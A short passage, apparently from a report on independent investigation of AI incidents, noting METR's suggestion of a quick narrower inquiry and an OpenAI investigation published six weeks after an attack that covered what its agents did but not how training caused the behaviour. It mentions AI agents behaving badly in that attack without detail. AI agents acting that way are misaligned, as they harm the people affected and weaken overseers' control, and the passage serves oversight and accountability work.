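| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also suggested that a narrower first investigation could publish the basic facts sooner, and the work at OpenAI comes close to that. Its findings were published about six weeks after the attack and answered most of the questions about what the agents did. It left out other questions, such as how training produced this behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Answering those would require the kinds of access in the lower half of the table, and OpenAI currently decides whether anyone gets that access.
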